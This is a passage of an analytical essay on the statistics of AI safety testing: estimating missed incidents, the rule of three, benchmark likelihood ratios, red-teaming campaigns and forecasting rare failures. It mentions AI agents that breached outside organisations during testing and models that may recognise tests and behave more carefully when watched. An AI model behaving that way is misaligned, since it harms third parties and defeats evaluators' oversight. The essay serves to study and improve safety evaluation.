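The average delay will also tend to be too short at first. A breach from June 2026 that nobody discovers for two years can't appear in any list made this year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025 when one of its executives appeared before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. If that review finds older cases, the average delay will rise, even though nobody has become slower at finding new ones.

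The evidence is also biased towards companies that were able to look for failures. OpenAI and Anthropic had enormous archives of their models' activity and the staff to search them. When somebody downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private machine, the developer has no such archive. A search of 481 million transcripts is reassuring about the activity those transcripts cover, but it provides little evidence about other developers' models.

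### Estimating what two detectors missed

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many failures nobody found. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. For AI failures, the method requires two detectors that work independently, such as an automated log search and user complaints.

Suppose that the log search finds 40 failures and the complaints reveal 30, with 12 failures on both lists. The complaints therefore picked up 12 of the 40 failures in the log search, or 30%. If they pick up 30% of all failures, and they found 30 in total, there must be about 100:

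estimated total = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different failures (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 appear on neither. The estimated total is sensitive to the overlap. It would have been 150 if only eight failures had appeared on both lists, and 75 if 16 had. Investigators also have to work out whether two reports describe the same event, which can be difficult when the victim's report doesn't name a model.

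The method assumes that a failure's presence on one list doesn't change its chance of appearing on the other. Detectors often violate this assumption by finding the same easy cases. Suppose there are 100 failures, half conspicuous and half subtle, and each of two detectors finds 60% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each detector then finds 35 failures, with 18.5 in common on average, and the formula estimates a total of about 66. The estimate misses about a third of the failures because both detectors were poor at finding the subtle ones.

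A complete blind spot is worse. Suppose that there are really 200 failures, but 100 of them leave no trace in the logs, and both detectors read only logs. They could still find 40 and 30 with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be 100. Nothing in the numbers would warn the investigators that they had missed half the problem. (Detectors that specialise in different failures cause the opposite error, because their small overlap makes the total look too large.)

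The formula is unreliable for Anthropic's two scans because they were far from independent. The first found three incidents, and the wider one found the same three plus one more, so the formula gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean that none are left. But Anthropic ran both scans, AI did much of the searching each time, and the company already knew about all four incidents when it began the wider scan. Both scans also looked for models that had reached the internet, so neither would be a good way to find a failure that didn't involve reaching the internet.

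METR's investigation could provide a better second detector. Anthropic agreed to give METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents. If METR chose its own search methods, a finding of no further incidents would be stronger evidence than the same finding from another scan by Anthropic. Records from possible victims would be better still, since they don't depend on what an AI developer decided to log.

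### How complete the incident records are

Public databases can only be as complete as the reports that reach them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news coverage. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September, describes breaches of three organisations between April and July. Anthropic had by then found a fourth incident, from January, but didn't announce it for another eight days. The entry accurately reported what was public, but readers had no way to tell that its count of incidents was too low.

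Nobody can calculate what share of failures such a database contains, because the true number is unknown. Data are also lacking on harms other than breaches by AI agents. Bengio and colleagues describe AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but found only limited systematic data on how common or severe they are. A collection of examples can prove that a harm occurs without showing whether it is becoming more frequent.

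Mandatory reporting should raise the reporting rate, but existing laws set a high threshold for what must be reported. The Illinois text mostly covers incidents that have already caused death, injury or catastrophe, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which also requires adversarial testing, obliges providers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The Act defines these largely by their results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. An intrusion that exposes a dangerous tendency but does little damage may fall outside both laws.

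Under voluntary reporting, the company decides when to disclose a failure. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, along with six reports. None covered the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about for more than a month. The framework puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", apparently for security reasons. This makes some sense, since announcing a vulnerability before the system's owner can fix it invites others to exploit it. But the owner needs to know at once, and OpenAI's email had reached the government only six days before the framework was published. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian inquiry that the company now notifies affected parties immediately and would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

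A company with a duty to report failures can comply by finding fewer of them. Suppose there are 1,000 failures, and companies detect 20% and report a quarter of those, so the public hears of 50. A new law then doubles the reporting rate to 50%, but companies respond by searching half as hard and detect only 10%. The public still hears of 50, and the companies now know about 100 failures instead of 200. A reporting law therefore works better if companies must also keep logs, search them, and state how much they searched and by what method.

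## What a clean test result proves

A company that tests its chatbot and finds no failures knows more than one that has simply received no complaints, because it knows where it looked and how many times. Suppose the chemistry company sends its chatbot 520 requests for help with poisons and gets 520 refusals. It announces that it looked, found nothing, and therefore considers the risk low. That conclusion needs at least five premises:

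1. The requests covered the ways in which people could get dangerous help after release.
2. The chatbot behaved in the test as it would with real users.
3. The testers would have recognised a failure if they had seen one.
4. They made enough attempts that a dangerous chatbot would probably have failed at least once.
5. Any failure rate low enough to escape the test is also low enough to accept, given how many people will use the product and how much damage one failure could do.

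The company can be wrong about any of these while telling the truth about its 520 refusals. If every request fits into one message, the test can't reveal the five-message gap in the filter. The chatbot might recognise the test and refuse more carefully than usual. A grader with no training in chemistry might mistake a workable recipe for nonsense. A fault that appears once in 2,000 requests will probably not appear in 520. That rate may be tolerable for rude answers, but not for instructions that could kill many people.

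Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a trial reports no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such research, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. Testers can calculate how much evidence a given number of clean attempts provides, but only if they would have recognised a failure.

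### When finding nothing counts as evidence

If finding a failure would make it more probable that a chatbot is dangerous, then testing for one and not finding it must make that less probable, at least slightly. The common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore wrong if taken literally. The reason, given in an essay on the website Read the Sequences, is that the probability before the test is a weighted average of the probabilities after each possible result. If one of them is higher than the average, the other has to be lower.

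How much lower depends on how likely the testers were to find a failure if there was one to find. The likelihood ratio measures this. For a clean result, it is

likelihood ratio = probability of a clean result if the system is dangerous / probability of a clean result if it is acceptable

Multiplying the prior odds that the system is dangerous by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 means the clean result is strong evidence of safety.

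Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its filter has a serious gap, or odds of 1 to 1. It hires a thorough team that would find such a gap 90% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. The team finds nothing. The likelihood ratio is 0.10/1, or 0.1, so the probability of a gap falls from 50% to about 9%. A careless team that would find the gap only 10% of the time could submit the same report, but the likelihood ratio would then be 0.9, and the probability would fall only to about 47%.

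What a clean result proves also depends on how likely a gap seemed before the test. If the company had good reason to be 90% sure that the filter had a gap, even the thorough team's clean result would leave a 47% probability of one.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that missing evidence counts only when researchers had strongly expected to find it. Scientists who study the distant past routinely use missing evidence, even when they had little hope of finding it. Brewer defends the practice because it gives them a framework for investigating their other assumptions. The likelihood ratio avoids part of the objection because it has no cut-off below which a clean result stops counting. But a company with a weak clean result would still benefit from following Brewer's advice and investigating how its testers might have missed something.

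### The rule of three

Nobody knows how likely the testers were to see a failure, because that depends on the failure rate they are trying to learn. But statisticians can calculate which failure rates would make a clean result unlikely.

Suppose a model fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances in another. The probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time, set it equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms:

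(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The result is called the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) offered the rule as a reminder to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death could still have a true death rate of 3%. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

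For the company's 520 refusals, the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 requests. If the service answers a million requests a day, all similar to the test prompts, a failure rate of 0.57% would mean about 5,700 failures a day.

Most requests aren't about poisons. If one in 10,000 were, there would be 100 a day, and the same failure rate would produce about four failures a week. To show that a service with a million risky requests a day fails less than once a day, testers would need about three million clean trials, and about 1.1 billion to show that it fails less than once a year.

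The 95% confidence level means that a model with a failure rate of 0.57% would pass all 520 prompts only 5% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below 0.57% also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%. The 0.57% is an upper confidence limit, not an estimate of the failure rate, which could be zero.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the bound as a cautious estimate can lead to bad decisions. If the company tests one filter with 100 prompts and another with 1,000, and neither fails, the upper bounds are about 3% and 0.3%. A manager who treats these as failure rates will think the first filter is ten times as dangerous, but the bounds differ only because her staff tested it a tenth as much. The paper recommends being candid instead of conservative, which means using all existing knowledge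 about the failure rate and considering the full range of remaining uncertainty.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers had to deal with these numbers decades before anyone tested a chatbot. A common requirement for computers on civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the requirement was not excessive. They asked how anyone could show that a program met it.

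Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer began with no opinion about its reliability. Littlewood and Strigini showed that the observer should put the chance of another t hours without failure at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000, but only a 10% chance of another 9,000. A 50% chance of another billion requires a billion failure-free hours of observation first, or about 114,000 years.

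An observer with good reasons to trust the program could be more confident, but most of that confidence would have to come from those reasons, not the test. If engineers can test for only 1,000 hours and want to conclude that the program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, they essentially need to have believed that before they started. A good track record helps less than one might hope. If a company has used the same methods to build ten products that were all reliable enough, and the observer knows nothing else about those methods, the chance that the eleventh will be reliable enough is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%.

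Finding and repairing faults doesn't avoid the problem. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later repairs remove rarer ones. In data from some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running time. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to become confident that it hadn't except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. A developer that patches its chatbot after red-teaming therefore can't assume that earlier clean results still apply to it.

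Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, reached the same conclusion in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

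Butler and Finelli did find an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. The amount of testing needed depends on how many inputs a system has to handle, so a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if engineers can test it with ten inputs a second. Chatbots share some of this advantage, since a developer can run many copies at once and send them prompts faster than any user types. But Butler and Finelli also noted that somebody has to decide whether each output is correct. When a chatbot writes a chemical recipe, a chemist needs more time to check it than the chatbot took to write it.

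Their pessimism had some influence on practice. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but recognises that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

The best-known version of the calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock on how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

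That is the best case, with no deaths. If the cars did kill people at about the same rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. In a RAND statement quoted by Fortune (2016), Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. By the rule of three, 10 million miles without a death would not rule out a death rate about 27 times that of human drivers.

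Common failures take far fewer miles to test for. Human drivers are involved in 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would show that driverless cars do no worse. Real driverless cars will injure some people, which raises the number of miles needed, but a developer could still collect useful evidence about injuries long before it could draw any conclusions about deaths.

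### What a clean benchmark can rule out

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts or tasks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the old arithmetic to AI safety benchmarks. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who claims no new mathematics. One of its most useful calculations shows how often a model with a given failure rate would pass every prompt:

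| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | <0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Each entry is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the figures are correct. Kaur calls them false-certification probabilities, which is fair if the failure rate is unacceptable. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100.

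Kaur disputes some critics' suggestion that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and for common failures the numbers support Kaur's view. A model that fails on one prompt in 100 has only a 0.5% chance of passing every prompt in AdvBench, so a clean result is strong evidence that the model fails less often than that on similar prompts. Testers need only 299 prompts to keep the chance of such a model passing below 5%. Ruling out common failures is valuable because users would run into them within hours of release.

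If a failure occurs once in 10,000 prompts, 95% of models with that failure would pass AdvBench, so passing is almost no evidence that a model is free of it. The failure rates are assumptions, and Kaur doesn't claim to know which dangers are this rare. Published estimates are sparse, and Kaur describes the true rates for chemical, biological and nuclear misuse as contested and largely unmeasured.

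Showing that a repair has worked also takes far more prompts than showing that a failure is uncommon. Suppose engineers have cut a model's failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Testers would need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 520 prompts for each, the chance would be about 23%.

### Why the answer depends on which rates one compares

Kaur also works out the likelihood ratio for a clean benchmark. If a dangerous model fails at rate p₁ and an acceptable one at the lower rate p₀, then after n clean trials

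likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

Kaur's main example sets the failure rate per prompt at 0.001 for a dangerous model (p₁) and 0.0005 for an acceptable one (p₀), with 520 prompts (n). The dangerous model would pass every prompt 59.4% of the time and the acceptable one 77.1% of the time, a ratio of 0.77. A company that was 50% sure its model was dangerous before the test would be 44% sure after a clean result.

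This result is less damning than it looks. Kaur made the acceptable rate half the dangerous one because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim, but such similar models are hard to tell apart with a short test. If the company is instead worried about a failure rate of 0.01 and would accept 0.0005, the likelihood ratio is about 0.007, and a suspicion of 50% falls to less than 1%. The same 520 refusals barely help distinguish a failure rate of 0.001 from 0.0005 but are excellent evidence against a rate of 0.01, so anyone who quotes a likelihood ratio has to state both rates.

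With very rare failures, adding prompts eventually becomes impractical. If the dangerous model fails less than about 1.4 times in 100,000 and the acceptable one half as often, not even 100,000 clean prompts would halve the odds of danger. Kaur thinks developers should stop enlarging benchmarks for such failures and look for other kinds of evidence. (There are also ways of extrapolating from the failures a test does find to rarer ones, but they need further assumptions.)

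Kaur's formulas show that one observed failure does not always tell us more than a clean result. The next table uses them to compare the likelihood ratios for no failures and exactly one failure in 520 prompts. Ratios above 1 are evidence of danger, and ratios below 1 are evidence of safety.

| Dangerous rate | Acceptable rate | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
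| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

When the dangerous rate is 0.0001, one failure nearly doubles the odds of danger, while a clean result barely changes them. The two results are equally strong evidence when the dangerous rate is about 0.00133, and above that the clean result is stronger. At 0.002, for instance, a clean result cuts the odds by about 40%, while one failure raises them by 19%.

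Once the dangerous rate passes about 0.0027, a single failure in 520 prompts becomes evidence of safety. At 0.01, a dangerous model would fail about five times and an acceptable one between two and three times, so a single failure points towards the acceptable model. Kaur is right that a clean result at this rate carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, but both results are evidence of safety.

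These ratios concern how often a model fails. To show that it can fail at all, one reproduced failure is still enough.

### A search that can tell models apart

Kaur extends the calculation to red-teaming by treating each campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains, because red-teamers change their attempts as they learn. A second trial would require a different person to start again without seeing the first person's notes.

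Suppose a campaign would produce a failure 90% of the time against a dangerous chatbot and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, perhaps because the graders occasionally mistake textbook chemistry for a recipe. If the campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is

(1 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.11

In Kaur's main example, where the two failure rates were 0.001 and 0.0005, one clean red-teaming campaign provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts.

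If the graders were much less careful, the campaign might also "succeed" against 85% of acceptable chatbots. The ratio for a clean campaign would then rise to 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, and it would take more than five clean campaigns to provide as much evidence as one with careful graders. If the campaign succeeded 90% of the time against both kinds of chatbot, the ratio would be exactly 1, and a clean result would provide no evidence that the chatbot was acceptable.

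The attack success rate against the dangerous chatbot is 90% in all these cases, so that figure alone can't show how much a clean result is worth. That depends on the gap between the two rates. Kaur exaggerates in one caption, describing a difference of two orders of magnitude between careful and careless campaigns. In bits, a logarithmic scale, the paper's figures are 15.85 for five careful campaigns and 2.92 for five careless ones, a factor of about five.

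Kaur invented these success rates to illustrate the mathematics. To measure the first, a developer needs a model it knows to be dangerous. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures catch them. Measuring the second requires a model the developer knows to be acceptable, which is harder to get. Even a carefully measured rate could be too high for a new model if that model, unlike the one used to measure the rate, can tell that it is being tested.

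### Why 520 prompts may count as fewer trials

The rule of three and the benchmark calculations assume that prompts are independent, but testers often write several versions of the same request. For example, they might rephrase a request for a gas recipe as a school assignment, a scene in a novel and a safety lecture. A model that refuses one version is more likely to refuse the others, so each extra version adds less information than a new request would.

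Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ
effective number of trials = n / design effect

Suppose the 520 prompts consist of 52 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the test is equivalent to about 274 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. If every prompt in a family always gave the same result (ρ = 1), the test would be equivalent to only 52 independent trials, and the bound would be nearly 6%. Kaur cautions that this method is an approximation and recommends a statistical model that represents the correlation directly.

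Running the same prompt several times raises a similar problem. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but didn't say how many were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that drew a harmful response (1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%), but not the share of harmful responses, which are what users receive.

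Extra trials don't help if the prompts are unlike what users will type. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that real users had typed into chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. But most of those users were not attackers, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks. The benchmark prompts may be much closer to what an attacker would type than to what an ordinary user would. Without evidence of how well the prompts match real use, we can't use a clean benchmark result to put an upper limit on how often the model will fail after release.

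### Claiming that a capability is absent

Developers sometimes go beyond claiming that failures are rare and say that a model lacks a dangerous capability altogether, such as the ability to plan the synthesis of a nerve agent. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 paper from the ICML machine learning conference, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi show how to make such claims testable. The developer chooses a success rate, such as one in 100 attempts, below which the capability counts as absent. Testers then check whether they saw few enough successes to reject a true rate at or above that threshold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had used too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

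They also offer a way to save effort. Instead of fixing the number of trials in advance, testers can update the evidence as results come in and stop when it is strong enough in either direction. When the capability really is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. (Testers need a procedure designed for this, because stopping an ordinary test whenever the results look good makes false reassurance more likely.)

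Testing for many capabilities pushes the required number of clean trials back up. Suppose a model has 20 dangerous capabilities, each exactly at the threshold, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the model. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 20, which roughly doubles the number of clean trials needed for each capability.

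Even a test with enough trials covers only the methods that the testers used. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capabilities. The rule of three is consistent with this because it bounds only how often a model succeeds under one procedure, and better elicitation might get much more out of the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise judged that tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

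How much it matters that a test may underestimate a model depends partly on how well the model scored. UK AISI considers it reasonable to argue that a system is safe because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous when its capabilities are low, but thinks confidence in this argument should fall as scores approach the danger threshold. If a chatbot gets 5% on a chemistry exam and the company considers 60% dangerous, the testers could have badly underestimated the chatbot and the conclusion that it is safe would still hold. If it gets 58%, a slightly better prompt could push it past the threshold.

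## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Two chatbots can each refuse all 520 requests for poison even if one came closer to answering. That one might answer a given request once in 200 tries, while the other would refuse it every time. Repeating the request would reveal the difference, and statisticians can use such near misses to estimate failures that a test was too small to show.

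### Forecasting from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict a model's worst behaviour over far more prompts than they had tested. They began with the probability that a prompt, sent once, produces the unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate this by collecting many answers to the same prompt, or calculate the model's probability of writing one particular harmful sentence.

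The prompts most likely to cause a failure often account for most of the risk. Suppose users send 100,000 different prompts, of which 99,999 have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a recipe for poison gas and the last has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one recipe is then almost exactly 20%, because all the other prompts together add less than a hundredth of a percentage point. But small probabilities can also add up. If each of the 100,000 prompts had a one-in-100,000 chance, the chance of at least one recipe would be about 63%.

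The forecast has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of prompts, say 1,000, from the population that users will send, and estimate each prompt's probability p.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to find the score that one prompt in 100,000 would reach, and convert it back to a probability.

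The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel type, which produces a straight line on this scale.

In an invented example, the fitted line rises by 0.5 with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

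| Rarity of the prompt | Score | Probability of a recipe | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably have recorded 1,000 refusals. But according to the forecast, a set of 100,000 prompts would probably include one that gets the model to comply about a fifth of the time.

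### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A model without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each question. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability.

Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of the worst-prompt forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of over 1,000 on average. In many of those misses, the forecast and actual probabilities were both tiny, since the average difference was less than two percentage points.

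The method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, did so 72% of the time. Overestimates may waste engineers' time, but underestimates are more dangerous because they give developers false reassurance.

These results are early and concern Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which Anthropic has since replaced. Most of the experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence, although a chatbot can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment that accepted any answer containing a key ingredient or step, 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

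The method did worse in a later test on real users' prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. For one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

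They say this happens because a small test can miss an entire kind of prompt. In another experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, whereas a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The ten highest scores in the test came from ordinary attempts, so a line through those scores couldn't predict the scores of the optimised attacks. Jones and colleagues' prompts may have been easier to forecast because one model wrote them all from similar instructions.

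To make the forecasts more accurate, Schwarzer and Niekum retrained the model so that its worst behaviour followed the line. This reduced the squared forecast error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60. When they trained without a restriction against raising the risk, the forecasts also improved, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. They trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

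*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of any harmful answer, as judged by another model, rather than the probability of the fixed sentence. Its forecasts for unseen prompts were accurate, but it used 30% of its prompts to predict the other 70%, which is much easier than predicting 90,000 from 900.

### Good–Turing estimation and residual risk

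Jones's method forecasts a behaviour that testers have already thought to measure. A company may also want to know how likely it is to meet a kind of failure it has never seen. Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, addresses this question:

probability that the next failure is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / total failures seen

Suppose testers watch 10,000 chatbot sessions and record 200 failures, at most one per session. They sort the failures into 30 types, of which 12 occurred exactly once. The testers could easily have missed any of those 12 types, so they probably missed some others. The chance that the next failure is of a new type is about 12/200, or 6%. The chance that the next session contains such a failure is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

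In a million similar sessions after release, the company should therefore expect about 1,200 failures of types that its testers never saw. It can't tell from this estimate how many different types those failures will include. One formula predicts how many new types further testing will reveal, but it can become unstable once the additional sample is larger than the original, according to *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026).

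If the testers see no failures, the formula gives zero, which is too optimistic, and they are better off with the rule of three. Software engineers can put a figure on the risk even when they have found no bugs. They often test programs by fuzzing, which means feeding in huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (2018), short for "Software Testing as Species Discovery", suggests counting the different paths that the inputs take through the program, whether or not anything goes wrong. The estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a new vulnerability, provided that any undiscovered vulnerability lies on an unexplored path. Engineers call this the residual risk.

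In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to AI agents. They devised an upper limit on the chance of a new type of failure, and the limit remains valid even if developers stop testing as soon as the results look good. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which they had identified 538 categories of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new category in the next session was below 10%. Showing that the chance was below 0.1% would take far more.

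The estimated risk also depends on how testers sort the failures. If "deletes a customer's files" and "deletes the backups" each occurred once, and testers combine them into one category called "deletes data", fewer categories will have occurred only once. The estimate will then fall even though the agent hasn't changed. The estimate also doesn't account for severity, so a new way of misspelling a name counts as much as a new way of helping a poisoner.

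### Oversampling risky cases

Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns poisons. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about one of them, which is too few to learn anything. Testers can instead make half of the sample poison requests and correct for this afterwards by giving each result a weight:

weight = share of such requests in real use / share in the test

For poison requests, the weight is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the chatbot fails on five of the 500 poison requests and none of the others, the estimated failure rate in real use is

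5 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.00001

or one failure in 100,000 requests. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used it to estimate how often a model would produce a particular rare word. It can be very efficient when testers know where to look. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports standard errors of only about 1% of the estimate for models that fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 tries.

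Testers can oversample answers as well as prompts. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collected its answers, and weighted each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the altered one. The results matched those of ordinary sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors often lack.

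The method can fail badly if testers choose the wrong cases. Suppose the chatbot in the example also gives dangerous advice in one of every 100 conversations about cleaning products, which make up 2% of real use. The true failure rate is then 21 in 100,000, but the 500 non-poison requests in the test include only about ten on cleaning. There is a 90% chance that none of these fails, in which case the testers report a rate 21 times too low. If one does fail, its weight is about 2, and the estimate jumps to roughly ten times the true rate. If the testers had left out cleaning products altogether, more testing would not have corrected the error.

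*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes this problem in small language models, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no prompt that triggered them and estimated their probability as zero. An auditor who didn't know the true rate could easily mistake that zero for evidence of safety. Parulekar and Liu suggest that people auditing catastrophic risks may prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

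Another approach reaches rare cases in stages. Testers keep the prompts that produce the worst tenth of responses, search near them for others at least as bad, keep the worst tenth again, and so on. Six rounds reach a one-in-a-million event. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a version of this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often prompts cause GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write far too much text. But they assembled the prompts mathematically from another model's vocabulary, and they caution that their probabilities are not estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

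### A determined attacker

Forecasting, Good–Turing estimation and reweighting all assume that use after release will resemble the test, or will differ from it in ways testers can measure. They also assume that users don't change what they type in response to the chatbot. These assumptions approximately hold for millions of people asking about homework, but not for somebody trying to make poison gas.

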